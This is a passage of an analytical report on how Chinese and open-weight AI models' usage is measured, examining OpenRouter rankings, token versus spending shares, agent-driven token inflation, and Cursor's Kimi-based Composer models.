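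However, router customers don't choose models on price alone. In the 2025 study, Aubakirova and colleagues compared each model's price with its use and found almost no relationship. A 10% lower price went with only about 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Claude Sonnet 4, which cost customers an average of $1.94 per million tokens, was used more than Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost $0.15. Comparing different models doesn't show how customers respond when a price changes, and in November 2026 the four most used models were all cheap Chinese ones. But OpenRouter's customers were willing to pay for quality in 2025, so a fixed preference for the cheapest option can't explain their later move to Chinese models.

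Their readiness to change models is better documented. Aubakirova and colleagues followed groups of users who started using a model in the same month. The groups that kept the most users started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, and only about 40% of those users were still using the model in the fifth month. Later groups left much faster. Some DeepSeek users left and then returned, apparently after trying the alternatives. In Menlo's survey from about the same time, only 11% of companies had changed suppliers in a year. The difference is large, although the two figures aren't directly comparable because leaving a model is a smaller step than leaving a supplier.

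Open-weight models had 56% of tokens on Vercel's gateway in August, 30.9% on Databricks in early November and 19% in Menlo's September survey of enterprises. The definitions and dates differ, but the share is lower where the customers are more like ordinary companies, which suggests that it depends heavily on whose usage is counted. For a typical large American company, a fifth to a third of tokens is a much better guess than the majority that Chinese models have on OpenRouter.

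OpenRouter's rankings can show the right trend even if its customers are unusual, as long as the customers stay the same. A constant preference for new models, for example, couldn't explain why Chinese models' share rose from almost nothing to more than half. But OpenRouter's token volume grew 29-fold in a year, so about 97% of today's tokens must come from new customers or from extra use by old ones. The November 2025 and November 2026 rankings could therefore describe quite different groups of people. Still, the trend is easier to believe because open-weight models' share also rose on Vercel, on Databricks and in Menlo's survey.

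### Where OpenRouter's customers are

OpenRouter's weekly rankings are worldwide, so they include use by developers in China and the rest of Asia. The 2025 study is the best guide to how much. Aubakirova and colleagues located users by billing address because location data from the requests were imprecise or anonymised. They acknowledge that a billing address can give the wrong location when a third party pays the bill or a company has one account for offices in several countries.

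| Billing country | Share of tokens in the 2025 study |
|---|---|
| United States | 47.2% |
| Singapore | 9.2% |
| Germany | 7.5% |
| China | 6.0% |
| South Korea | 2.9% |
| Netherlands | 2.7% |
| United Kingdom | 2.5% |
| Canada | 1.9% |
| Japan | 1.8% |
| India | 1.6% |
| All others | 16.8% |

By continent, North America had 47.2% of tokens, Asia 28.6%, Europe 21.3% and Oceania 1.2%, so about 70% came from mostly Western regions. These figures don't quite match the table, where the United States and Canada together have 49.1%, more than the continent list gives for all of North America. The difference is small, but it's a reason not to rely on the decimals.

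Singapore, with about six million people, used more OpenRouter tokens than Germany and more than South Korea, Japan and India combined. Many Chinese technology companies run their foreign business from Singapore, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China. Some of Singapore's traffic therefore probably comes from Chinese developers who use a Singaporean account to reach American models. If all of it did, Chinese users would have accounted for about 15% of OpenRouter's tokens.

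The Chinese share of users looks lower when judged by the language of requests. Simplified Chinese made up 5.0% of tokens and English 82.9%. Because Chinese programmers often send code and instructions in English, 5% is probably too low, and the true share for 2025 is likely between 5% and 15%. A share that size couldn't account for most of the traffic that Chinese models have today.

But Asia's share grew quickly, from about 13% at the start of the study to 31% at the end, though the study calls this a share of spending in one place and a share of tokens in another. Chinese models had at least 53% of all tokens in November 2026. If Asia still had 31% of tokens then, and all of them went to Chinese models, the other 22 points would have come from the remaining 69% of traffic. Customers outside Asia would therefore have sent Chinese models at least 32% of their tokens. If Asia's share had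 grown to 45%, that minimum would fall to about 15%. The real figure is surely higher in both cases, because Asian customers use Claude and GPT too. The separate data on American business customers, who were sending about half of their tokens to Chinese models by the summer, also suggest that geography explains only part of the Chinese lead.

Much less is known about Europe. Its share of OpenRouter's weekly spending stayed between the mid-teens and the low twenties throughout the study, which doesn't divide European traffic by model. Germany's share was three times the United Kingdom's, a gap that is hard to explain by the size of their economies and may reflect a few large accounts. Journal du Net found that models from Mistral, the leading European developer, had only 0.6% of OpenRouter's traffic over the year to August 2026. European customers must therefore have sent nearly all their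 tokens to models from elsewhere, but that figure doesn't distinguish American models from Chinese ones.

### Free models and unnamed tests

Model makers sometimes offer a new model for free on OpenRouter, usually to attract attention or to test it. A developer may run huge jobs on it that they would never pay for, and those tokens count in the rankings like any others.

A free model can top the rankings within days of its launch. *Chinese AI models take top six spots in global usage rankings* (2026), published by China's trade promotion council (CCPIT), reports that Alibaba launched Qwen3.6 Plus on a Thursday in early April. By that Sunday, the free version had processed 4.6 trillion tokens, the most of any model that week. An earlier preview of the same model came third with 1.64 trillion. All of the top six models that week were Chinese, but the ranking doesn't show how many of the Qwen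 users would have paid for it.

Some test models don't carry their maker's name. In the spring, the digital marketing company Digital Applied reported that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro had first appeared on OpenRouter as "Hunter Alpha", before it led the rankings under its own name with 4.65 trillion tokens a week. While a model is anonymous, outsiders can't assign its tokens to a country, and developers who try it don't know whether they are choosing a Chinese model. OpenRouter still runs such tests. In early December, its *LLM Rankings* listed Tinsel Alpha, whose author appeared only as "stealth", with 686 billion tokens in a week.

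American companies have also given models away. According to Journal du Net, xAI was the most used developer on OpenRouter from September to November 2025, then dropped out of the top five. Its Grok models were free for part of that time, so Aubakirova and colleagues left xAI out of one of their charts on programming. The free version of Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra was also among the ten most used models in September and December. Some of the "American" traffic in the weekly totals may therefore come from free use of an open-weight model rather than from companies paying for Claude or GPT.

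Free use matters less over a longer period. Journal du Net calculated that free Chinese models handled only about 10% of OpenRouter's traffic while the share of all Chinese models was rising to nearly two thirds. If Chinese models had 66% of traffic in July and free ones made up 10 points of that, Chinese models would still have 62% of the remaining traffic after those free tokens were removed. Giveaways can't explain the overall shift to Chinese models, though they can put a particular model at the top for a week.

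### How few customers could move a ranking

A ranking by tokens gives the most weight to the heaviest users. Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*, cites a 281-fold gap in AI spending between the median enterprise user and one at the 99th percentile. If usage among router customers is similarly uneven, one heavy user counts as much as hundreds of typical ones. Agents widen these differences because they can run for hours unattended, and according to 岳 they now produce 80% of OpenRouter's tokens.

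A single account can shift a router's usage figures. Aubakirova and colleagues found that the share of traffic in which models used tools such as web search jumped in May 2025, and traced most of the jump to one large account. Willison (2025), a programmer who wrote a small tool for sending requests to OpenRouter, saw something similar on OpenRouter's usage page for the tool. On 3 August 2025 the tool's users processed 520 million tokens, 480 million (92%) of them with one model, Qwen3 14B. Willison guessed that "someone" had been running a lot of traffic through it.

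OpenRouter also ranks the apps that send it requests, but this list covers only apps that opt in, so it doesn't show how concentrated the overall traffic is. As Willison explains, an app gets credit only if its requests carry a label that identifies it. In mid-September the open-source agent Hermes led the list with 1.61 trillion tokens, about a third of the total for the top ten apps and twice as much as Claude Code in second place. A company that sent 5 trillion tokens a week without the label wouldn't appear on the list, although its tokens would still count towards the ranking of models.

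The size of recent swings suggests that large customers strongly affect the rankings. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017, the October update of V4.1-Flash, went from 65 trillion tokens in one week to 100 trillion in the next, according to 金融界's *OpenRouter最新数据测算* (2026), a short machine-written news item. That increase of 35 trillion was almost twice the combined traffic of the three American models among the nine busiest the week before. By early December the model had fallen back to about 78 trillion. Tencent's Hy4 flash, released on 16 November, reached roughly 24 trillion tokens a week and then lost 65% of that in seven days. The end of a special offer or the departure of a few big accounts seems more likely to explain that drop than thousands of developers leaving at the same time.

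### Reworking the November ranking

The figures usually cited for the week to 22 November, 111.16 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 19.21 trillion for American ones, cover only the nine most used models. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026) lists the three American models as OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

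Chinese models in the top nine accounted for 111.16 trillion tokens, or 53% of the week's total of 210 trillion, and American models in the top nine accounted for 19.21 trillion, or 9%. The remaining 79.6 trillion, or 38%, went to models outside the top nine. The ratio of nearly six to one between Chinese and American models would hold for the whole platform only if traffic to those other models divided in the same proportion. The Chinese share of all traffic could be anywhere from 53%, if the other models were all American, to 91%, if they were all Chinese.

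Neither extreme is plausible. MiniMax M3.1 Flash ranked seventh with 4.29 trillion tokens, so no model outside the top nine can have had more than that. At least 19 other models must therefore have shared the missing traffic, and they surely included older versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini as well as Chinese, French and Canadian models. Journal du Net, using OpenRouter's detailed data, put the Chinese share at nearly two thirds in July. At the same share in November, Chinese models would have had about 140 trillion tokens and all other models about 70 trillion. That is a very large lead, but much smaller than the one in the headlines.

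The same problem affects other weeks. The April figures come from the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive, the early November figures from DoNews' *全球AI大模型周调用量榜单出炉，中国产品拿下前五中四席*, and the September and October figures from Yicai Global and Chu. The percentages are rounded shares of all tokens on OpenRouter.

| Week in 2026 | All tokens | Listed Chinese models | Listed American models | Not assigned |
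|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–19 April | 20.6 trillion | 22% | 24% | 55% |
| 7–13 September | 127 trillion | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| 5–11 October | 172 trillion | 50% | 11% | 39% |
| 2–8 November | 210 trillion | 55% | 7% | 38% |
| 16–22 November | 210 trillion | 53% | 9% | 38% |

In the September week, the listed Chinese models had less than half of all tokens. The press reported it as the twentieth week in a row that Chinese models led. They very probably did lead that week, but the published totals don't prove it, because American models would have led by 65.8 trillion tokens to 61.2 trillion if all the unassigned tokens had gone to them.

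Totals for the top nine models can also change for reasons that have little to do with use. If an American model with 4 trillion tokens slipped from ninth place to tenth, the American total would lose all 4 trillion, even if developers used the model almost as much as before. This may partly explain why the American figure fell by 32% in the first full week of November and rose by 30% two weeks later.

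OpenRouter also ranks each version of a model separately, so DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and its October update take up two of the nine places. But when a test version and an official version of a Xiaomi model both appeared in the March ranking, Wallstreetcn's *For three consecutive weeks, the usage of domestic models has surpassed* (2026) merged them before choosing its top nine. Merging two Chinese versions frees a place for another model and adds that model's tokens to the totals. The March and November totals may therefore differ because of the change in counting rule as well as changes in what people used.

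### When Chinese models took the lead

The reported dates for Chinese models overtaking American ones on OpenRouter range from February to June 2026, mostly because people counted different things.

The earliest claim comes from *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026), which reported on 25 February that Chinese models accounted for 61% of all tokens on the platform. Aigazine, another technology site, reported that the ten busiest models had processed 8.7 trillion tokens, 5.3 trillion of them through Chinese models, so the 61% is a share of the top ten and not of the whole platform. Chu cites CNBC for a far lower range of 6% to 13% in the same month. That doesn't fit well with CNBC's enterprise series, as Park described it, in which the Chinese share was at least 30% every week from 8 February. The lower range may cover different customers or another measure of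 use. Published figures for the Chinese share on OpenRouter in February 2026 therefore range from 6% to 61%.

By the weekly token totals for the top nine models, Chinese models overtook American ones in early March. Lv (2026), in *Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers by Global Usage*, reported on 23 March that Chinese models had led for three weeks, so their lead began in the week of 2 March. American models were back in front in the week of 13 to 19 April, by 4.9 trillion tokens to 4.4 trillion. The unbroken run that Chinese media now celebrate started in the week ending 3 May.

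Journal du Net used daily figures for many more models and found that Chinese models moved ahead around 19 March and led almost every day after that. The two methods seem to disagree about who was ahead in mid-April, unless most of the days they didn't lead fell in that week. The daily analysis is more trustworthy, because the top-nine totals for that week left out more than half of all tokens and the gap between the two countries was only about 2% of OpenRouter's traffic.

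By Journal du Net's count, Chinese models passed American ones on OpenRouter in the second half of March. The News International reported this as news in June, about three months late. June is a plausible date for a different milestone, a majority of all OpenRouter's tokens, which Sacra estimates Chinese models had by then. Both dates are for OpenRouter's customers worldwide and can't be used as dates for Western developers.

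### What would settle the question

Anyone with some programming skill could fix most of the counting problem now. OpenRouter publishes daily token totals for the 50 most-used models and one combined total for the rest. Labelling those 50 by country of origin and by whether their weights are public would give much better sums than the weekly top nine, and would shrink the unassigned share from 38% to whatever falls outside the top 50. Counting free versions separately would also show how much of the traffic to each country's models people had paid for.

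Only OpenRouter can supply the other data missing from its rankings. It had billing addresses for the 2025 study, so it could publish how many tokens customers in each country, such as Germany or the United Kingdom, send to each model. It could also publish the share of each model's traffic that comes from that model's ten largest accounts. For the question about Western developers, the most useful number might be the median share of tokens that paying customers in the United States or Europe send to Chinese models, because a single account that can add 30 trillion tokens to a ranking would hardly change the median.

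Even perfect figures from OpenRouter would describe only people who use OpenRouter. To compare them with everyone else, researchers would need token counts by country from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the big cloud providers, but these companies have commercial reasons to keep the counts private. It would be easier to survey a random sample of Western developers, asking how they access models and roughly how much of their work goes to each one, and then compare router users with the rest. If, for example, router users sent 60% of their work to Chinese models and other developers sent 15%, researchers could measure how common router users are and correct the rankings for the difference.

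## Why shares of tokens and shares of spending differ

An average open-weight token costs much less than an average closed one, so open-weight models can process a large share of a company's tokens and still take a small share of its money. In the 2026 survey by Menlo Ventures, they had 19% of American enterprises' tokens but only 4% of spending on models. A short formula converts one share into the other:

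spend share = s·p / (s·p + (1 − s)·q)

Here, s is the open-weight share of tokens, p is the average price of an open-weight token, and q is the average price of a closed one. The numerator is spending on open-weight models, and the denominator is spending on all models.

According to 观察者网, Menlo puts the price of open-weight models at about $0.13 per million tokens and the price of closed models at about $0.70. Out of every 100 million tokens, 19 million go to open-weight models and cost $2.47, while 81 million go to closed models and cost $56.70. Open-weight models account for $2.47 of the $59.17 total, or 4.2% of spending, which rounds to Menlo's figure of 4%.

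Menlo's growth figures are also consistent with its token shares. Open-weight tokens grew 22.5-fold in the year to September 2026 and closed tokens 12.1-fold. Dividing their September 2026 shares, 19% and 81%, by those factors gives 0.84 and 6.69, which implies that open-weight models had about 11% of tokens a year earlier, the same share Menlo gives for September 2025.

These checks show that Menlo's figures are consistent with one another, not that they are accurate. Menlo may have calculated the 4% from its own token and price estimates, in which case the formula would reproduce it automatically. The figures could also be consistent even if the surveyed executives overlooked half of their companies' open-weight use.

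The formula also explains how open-weight models' share of spending fell from 6% to 4% while their share of tokens rose. 财联社 reported that their average price dropped from $0.45 to $0.13 per million tokens. At the old price, their 19% of tokens would have made up about 13% of all model spending, though companies would presumably have used fewer of them. Menlo's shares for 2025 imply that closed models cost about $0.87 per million tokens then, so their price fell by about a fifth, compared with 71% for open-weight models.

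Companies still spent more on open-weight models than a year before. Buying 22.5 times as many tokens at 29% of the old price costs about 6.5 times as much. If model spending grew 5.4-fold, as all enterprise AI spending did, open-weight spending grew only 3.6-fold. The best estimate may lie between the two. 岳's figures imply that spending on everything except finished applications grew about sevenfold. If model spending did too, open-weight spending grew nearly fivefold.

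### When open-weight models have most of the tokens

On Vercel's gateway, open-weight models accounted for 56% of tokens in August 2026 but 14% of spending. From these two shares, Vaughan-Nichols calculated that a token from a closed model cost about 7.8 times as much as one from an open-weight model. At that price gap, open-weight models would need about 89% of tokens to account for half of spending. In October, heise online reported that open-weight models had passed 70% of the gateway's tokens, which would have been about 23% of spending if the price gap hadn't changed.

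The gap does change, though. Rearranging the formula gives the relative price of a closed token in each sample:

| Sample, 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Price of a closed token, relative to an open-weight one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel, June | 29% | under 4% | more than 9.8 times |
| Vercel, July | 36% | 8.6% | 6.0 times |
| Vercel, August | 56% | 14% | 7.8 times |
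| Menlo, September | 19% | 4% | 5.4 times |

Much of this movement comes from changes in which open-weight models people use. In May, DeepSeek's share of the gateway's tokens jumped from under 1% to 17% while its share of spending stayed near 1%, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026). Other tokens must therefore have cost about 20 times as much as DeepSeek's on average. In July, customers also started using a lot of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models, Vercel found. This raised the average open-weight price and narrowed the gap with closed models.

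Comparing the most expensive closed model with a cheap open-weight one makes the price gap look much wider. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. DeepSeek charges $0.15 and $0.60 for V4.1-Flash off-peak and twice that at peak times, 凤凰网科技 reports. Fable's output is therefore 67 times as expensive off-peak and 33 times at peak. But companies also buy cheap closed models. On Vercel in July, OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano cost a sixth of the gateway's average price per token and DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost a sixteenth, so GPT-5-Nano was less than three times as expensive as V4 Flash.

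The formula also helps reconcile Vercel's 56% with Menlo's 4%. Vercel's customers used 127 open-weight tokens for every 100 closed ones in August. The enterprises in Menlo's survey used 23, fewer by a factor of 5.4. At Menlo's prices, those 23 tokens cost about $4.40 for every $100 spent on closed models, a further reduction by the same factor. About half of the difference therefore comes from counting different customers, and the other half from measuring spending instead of tokens.

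### Why a token is a poor measure of work

Two developers can use very different numbers of tokens for the same job, especially with agents. A model doesn't retain earlier requests, so an agent normally resends its task history at every step, including its instructions, the files it has read and the results of the commands it has run.

Suppose a coding agent starts with 20,000 tokens and adds 1,000 at each step. It sends 20,000 tokens at the first step, 21,000 at the next and 69,000 at the fiftieth. The 50 steps add up to about 2.2 million input tokens, although the task contains only 70,000 tokens of distinct text.

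The total also grows faster than the number of steps. An agent that needed 100 steps for the same task would send almost 7 million tokens, about three times as many as one that needed 50. If a company split its tasks equally between a model that took 50 steps and one that took 100, the model that took 100 would account for 76% of the input tokens. It would rank far ahead by tokens, even though both models had completed the same number of tasks.

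According to Menlo Ventures, agents now produce 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, or 130.9 trillion a week. Agent traffic overtook human traffic in early February and has since grown 37-fold, while human traffic has grown fivefold. Total traffic has grown about 21-fold, which greatly overstates the growth in human use.

The same pattern appears on Vercel's gateway. Vercel reports that in May, just under a quarter of requests ended with the model calling a tool, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, but these requests used well over half of all tokens. Kimi K3 used about twelve times as many tokens per request as its predecessor, K2.5, because customers gave it long agent tasks. By the end of July, its requests were as large as those sent to Claude Opus 4.8. Agents therefore inflate the token counts of closed models too, and there is no good evidence on whether they inflate the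 counts of open-weight or closed models more.

DeepSeek's agent software, Harness, is an extreme case. In early November the company said that Harness had 1.54 million daily users and processed about 92 trillion tokens a day, 凤凰网科技 reported. That is about 60 million tokens, or 45 million English words, per user per day. The daily total is three times OpenRouter's and, over a month, adds up to nearly as much as Menlo's estimate of 2,900 trillion open-weight tokens for all enterprises. Harness presumably has many users in China whom Menlo didn't count, but the comparison shows how much one agent product can add to a token total.

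Caching makes most of the repeated text cheap. A company running a model can store the results of processing the earlier part of a task, reuse them at the next step and charge less for that input. In the 50-step example, 97% of the input tokens are repeats that a cache could supply. DeepSeek's off-peak price for new input is $0.15 per million tokens, while Franzen reported $0.003 for cached input. At those prices, the input for the whole task would cost 33 cents without caching and 1.7 cents with perfect caching. Vercel's volume figures include all tokens, so a cached token counts as much as a new one that costs 50 times more. Caching also helps to explain why enterprises pay an average of only $0.70 per million tokens from closed models when new input to Fable 5.2 costs $8.

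Even without agents, tokens from different models aren't equivalent. Each developer uses its own tokenizer, a program that cuts text into tokens. If one tokenizer cuts a file into 10,000 tokens and another cuts it into 12,000, the second model appears to be used 20% more for the same file. Reasoning can make a larger difference. One model might write 2,000 tokens of reasoning before a short answer, while another writes 20,000. These tokens all count as output, so the second model gains token share even if its answer is no better.

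Low prices may also encourage people to use tokens carelessly. A developer paying $8 per million tokens has a reason to trim an agent's history or stop a task that isn't making progress, but at $0.15 it may not be worth the trouble. Some of the growth in cheap open-weight models' tokens could therefore be waste, though none of the platforms publishes figures showing how much.

### Why money misleads too

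The most detailed spending figures are estimates based on list prices. Databricks calculates "wallet share" by multiplying each model's tokens by the provider's published list price, using the lower rate for cached input, and warns that the result is "not what Databricks bills". It reports wallet shares, like token shares, separately for closed and open-weight models, so they don't show how spending divides between the two groups. At Menlo's average prices, the 30.9% of hosted tokens that went to open-weight models on Databricks in early November would come to about 8% of spending. This is a rough estimate, since Databricks' customers may buy a different mix of models.

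Vercel's spending figures also use list prices, which ignore the discounts that large customers can often negotiate. If Vercel customers had paid 20% below list price for closed models in August and full price for open-weight models, the open-weight share of spending would have been about 17% instead of 14%. Discounts on open-weight models would lower that share. An American host may also charge more or less for Kimi than Moonshot does, and DeepSeek's list price depends on the time of day because it has off-peak pricing.

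Payment records avoid the problem of list prices, but shares of spending can still change even if nobody changes which models they use. If closed models' average price fell from $0.70 to $0.35 and every company's usage stayed the same, open-weight models' share of spending in Menlo's data would double to 8%. Prices are moving fast enough for this to matter. Kharazian wrote in November that the average price per million tokens had fallen 21% in a month, while spending on tokens had risen 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. Ramp's customers therefore probably bought over 25% more tokens for almost the same money.

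The average price of a token can fall because customers switch to cheaper models, even if no provider cuts its prices. On Vercel's gateway, the average price rose by almost 20% in May, stayed flat in June and fell by 13.6% in July. Kitson reports a further fall of 23.2% in August. Vercel found that the July average would hardly have changed if customers had kept using June's mix of models. For example, the average OpenAI token cost 42% less in July than in June because 85% of the company's additional traffic went to GPT-5-Nano, a cheaper model.

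Expensive models have a larger share of spending than of tokens. *The AI ‘death zone’ is here* (Minevich, 2026) cites an analysis in which Anthropic had about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the spending. An average Anthropic token would therefore cost about seven times as much as an average token from anyone else. The article is an investor's commentary and doesn't identify the analysis, but Vercel's data show the same pattern. In July, Anthropic had 30% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway and 65% of the spending, and its tokens cost 4.4 times as much on average as other companies' tokens.

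Higher prices may reflect harder work. On Vercel, back-office agents' share of spending is about two and a half times their share of tokens, and Vercel says that a use's cost depends on "how expensive a wrong answer is". A company might reasonably pay much more for a model that makes fewer mistakes in its accounts. But a higher price doesn't always bring better results. In the Databricks coding tests that Le Monde Informatique reported, GPT-6 Luna matched Claude Opus 5.5 at a small fraction of the cost. If a company gave each model 1,000 such tasks, Luna would do half the work but account for only 3% of the spending. Both models are closed, so this problem isn't limited to comparisons with open-weight models.

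### Where the money for open-weight models goes

When a company pays to use a closed model, much of the money usually reaches the model's developer, even if a cloud company takes a cut. With an open-weight model, the developer may get nothing. Lindy, a 25-person start-up in San Francisco, switched its default model from Claude to DeepSeek V4 in June. 凤凰网科技 reports that Lindy now pays a hosting company, Atlas Cloud, for computing power and pays DeepSeek no licence fee. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, runs GLM and Kimi models on its own servers, so it spends money on hardware.

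Lindy said the change cut its model costs by about 95%. If companies responsible for half of all spending on closed models did the same, each $100 of spending would become $50 on closed models and $2.50 on open-weight ones. Open-weight models would then do half the work but receive under 5% of the spending. Lindy's saving is much larger than most companies could expect, and Menlo's token share of 19% makes it unlikely that so much work has moved. But open-weight models could still have only 4% of spending after a very large shift in what developers use.

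A rough calculation suggests that hosts receive much of the money spent on Kimi. At Menlo's average price, 2,900 trillion open-weight tokens a month would cost about $4.5 billion a year. If Kimi's 61% share of American open-weight spending applied to that total, companies would be spending about $2.8 billion a year on Kimi. Moonshot's annualized revenue from all sources was just over $1 billion in August, according to 凤凰网科技. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because Moonshot has probably grown since then and Menlo's token estimate seems to cover more countries than its market-share figures do. Even so, Moonshot's revenue would be a poor guide to how much companies use its models.

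Hosting revenue is hard to measure. In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026) estimates the market mainly from Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI, three start-ups that specialise in running open-weight models. Amazon and Microsoft probably also have a large share of the market, but Lambert hasn't seen either company report its open-weight revenue separately. Lambert calls the existing measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise".

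### Which unit to use for which question

Spending is the right measure of market size, ideally taken from invoices. By that measure, closed models have nearly all of the American enterprise market, and Menlo's 4% is a reasonable figure for open-weight models. For judging whether Chinese developers can pay for their next models, the developers' own revenue is a better measure, because much of what customers spend on open-weight models goes to the companies that host them.

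Neither share measures dependence well. A bank might spend 1% of its model budget on a copy of Qwen that checks every payment for fraud, and losing it could stop the bank's business for a day. The same bank might use billions of tokens to summarise old emails every night, a job it could move to another model by the next morning. To measure dependence, researchers would need to count the products that rely on a Chinese or open-weight model and ask how long replacing the model in each would take. An adoption rate comes closer to this than either share does, but it still counts unimportant uses.

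The best way to compare how much work models do would be to count completed tasks of similar difficulty. Databricks can do this in its own coding tests, but no one publishes a count for real use across the market. For American enterprises, the 19% share of tokens is a better stand-in than the 4% share of spending, because a price cut alone can't change it. It is still a rough guide. It would be too high if open-weight models needed more steps or longer reasoning to finish the same tasks, and too low if companies mostly gave them short, simple jobs and kept long agent tasks for Claude.

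## What coding tools and developer surveys can show

Programmers should be the easiest AI users to observe, because coding is one of the largest uses of paid models and nearly all programmers now use AI tools for it. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers worldwide between May and July, found that 90% used a coding agent at work at least weekly and 68% used one daily. JetBrains makes programming software and sells its own AI tools.

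But a coding tool's maker or the developer's employer often chooses the model, sometimes without telling the developer. DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the coding tokens on Vercel's gateway in July, but some of the gateway's customers may make coding tools themselves. One of those companies could switch thousands of programmers to another model by changing a line of code, so the gateway figures don't necessarily show what developers chose either.

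### How a tool picks a model

A coding tool can start every user on the same default model, automatically pick a model for each request, let users choose from a menu, or let them connect their own API key.

| How the tool picks | What the user can see | What the toolmaker can see | What the model's developer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Usually a model name, in a setting that many people never open | Every request, and whether the user changed the setting | Requests from the toolmaker's account, or nothing if another company hosts the model |
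| Automatic mode | Sometimes only the word "auto" | Which model answered each request | The same as for a default |
| Menu | The name that the toolmaker gives each model | The user's own choice | The same as for a default |
| User's own key | The supplier's name and a separate bill | Perhaps very little, if requests go straight to the supplier | The user's own account, if the key is for the developer's API |

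Companies can keep using a default model after there is no longer a good reason to. *Deepdive* (2026), a set of case studies on how technology companies choose developer tools, describes a European software company with 150 engineers. Its GitHub Copilot setup still used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which was ten months old, and many of the engineers didn't know whether they could change it. The legal and IT departments couldn't agree on a process for approving anything else. The company's use of GPT-4.1 therefore reflects that disagreement more than the engineers' opinion of the model.

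The problem extends beyond one company. The Pragmatic Engineer, an industry newsletter, surveyed its subscribers in early 2026 for *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026* (2026). About one in eight respondents used whatever model was the company default.

Model use is even harder to observe when a tool chooses the model automatically. Suppose a tool sends the easiest 70 of every 100 requests to a cheap open-weight model and the other 30 to Claude. A developer who notices Claude's name on the difficult answers may say in a survey that they use Claude, although most of their requests went to the open-weight model.

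Developers who pick a model from a coding tool's menu make a real choice, but only among the models listed. The menu in Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, includes the company's own open-weight model, Ergo. If a toolmaker leaves Chinese models off its menu, hardly anyone will use them in that tool, however good they are.

Developers who connect their own API key to a coding tool give the clearest evidence of which models they prefer, because they choose the supplier and pay the bill. JetBrains (2026) says its command-line agent Junie lets users do this, and lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Grok as examples. But setting up a key takes some effort, so these users are probably the ones who care most about which model they run.

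Claude Code is the coding tool that best indicates which model a developer uses, because Anthropic sells it with its own models. But developers can configure it to send requests to another provider. In mid-September, it ranked second among the apps on OpenRouter's public list. People who want only Claude have little reason to use a router, so some of those developers were probably running other companies' models in Claude Code.

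### Cursor and Composer

In March 2026 Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind Cursor, released a coding model called Composer 2. Cursor had more than a million daily users at the time, according to Tunguz. In its launch material, Anysphere presented Composer 2 as Cursor's own model and didn't mention that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

Anysphere had a strong reason to want its own model. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) explains that Cursor competes with Anthropic and OpenAI while depending on their models. Both companies also sell cheap flat-rate plans, which leaves Cursor little room to raise its prices. When Composer does a task, Anysphere doesn't have to pay a competitor for it.

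Tunguz argues that Anysphere had no comparable American base model to choose. In March the leading American open-weight models were eight months old on average, and the leading Chinese ones seven weeks. Kimi K2.5 was eight weeks old, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS was eight months old. Age is only a rough measure of quality, but models released a few months apart can differ a great deal, so the age gap is a plausible reason for the choice.

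People identified Composer 2's base model within a few hours of the launch. Tunguz says that a developer discovered it, and eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that users spotted references to Kimi and pressed the company for an explanation. The Decoder instead credits Moonshot employees who examined the model. The accounts are compatible if outsiders found the name first and Moonshot's staff then confirmed it. The disclosure depended on people examining the product, because the launch announcement did not name the base model.

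In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) on 20 March, Moonshot congratulated the Cursor team and said it was proud that Kimi K2.5 provided "the foundation". It added that Cursor used the model through Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership. Fireworks supplied inference, the computing that produces answers for users, and a platform for reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt many tasks and strengthens the behaviour that scores well.

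Anysphere confirmed the story but played down Kimi's role. According to eWeek, Lee Robinson, its vice-president of developer education, said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into the base, and the rest went into Cursor's own training. If so, Anysphere used about three times as much computing power on Composer 2 as Moonshot had used on K2.5. That is substantial, but it doesn't mean that three quarters of the model's ability came from Anysphere. Without Kimi, the company would have needed another base or the money to train one from scratch.

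Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger was more direct, calling it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base", according to the technology blog WhyOps. The omission may also have raised a licensing question. WhyOps reports that Kimi K2.5's licence requires commercial users with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display attribution, and that Cursor was about eight times over that level. The Decoder says Cursor's commercial licence ran through Fireworks, but it's unclear whether that arrangement changed the duty to credit Kimi.

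Anysphere released its next model, Composer 2.5, on 18 May. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* says that the model was again built on Kimi K2.5 and that it rivalled Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at a fraction of their price. The benchmarks that handyai lists in *Model Drop* mostly support the performance claim. On a test of software repairs in several programming languages, Composer 2.5 scored 79.8%, against 80.5% for Opus 4.7 and 77.8% for GPT-5.5. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, Composer 2.5 and Opus 4.7 both scored about 69%, well behind GPT-5.5 at 82.7%.

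Fireworks AI, which sells this kind of training and so has an obvious interest in the conclusion, cites Composer as proof that the next advantage in AI lies in "ownership of the post-training loop". But Anysphere did start with an eight-week-old open-weight model and, within months, had a model that scored close to Opus on two benchmarks. Other toolmakers can try the same thing.

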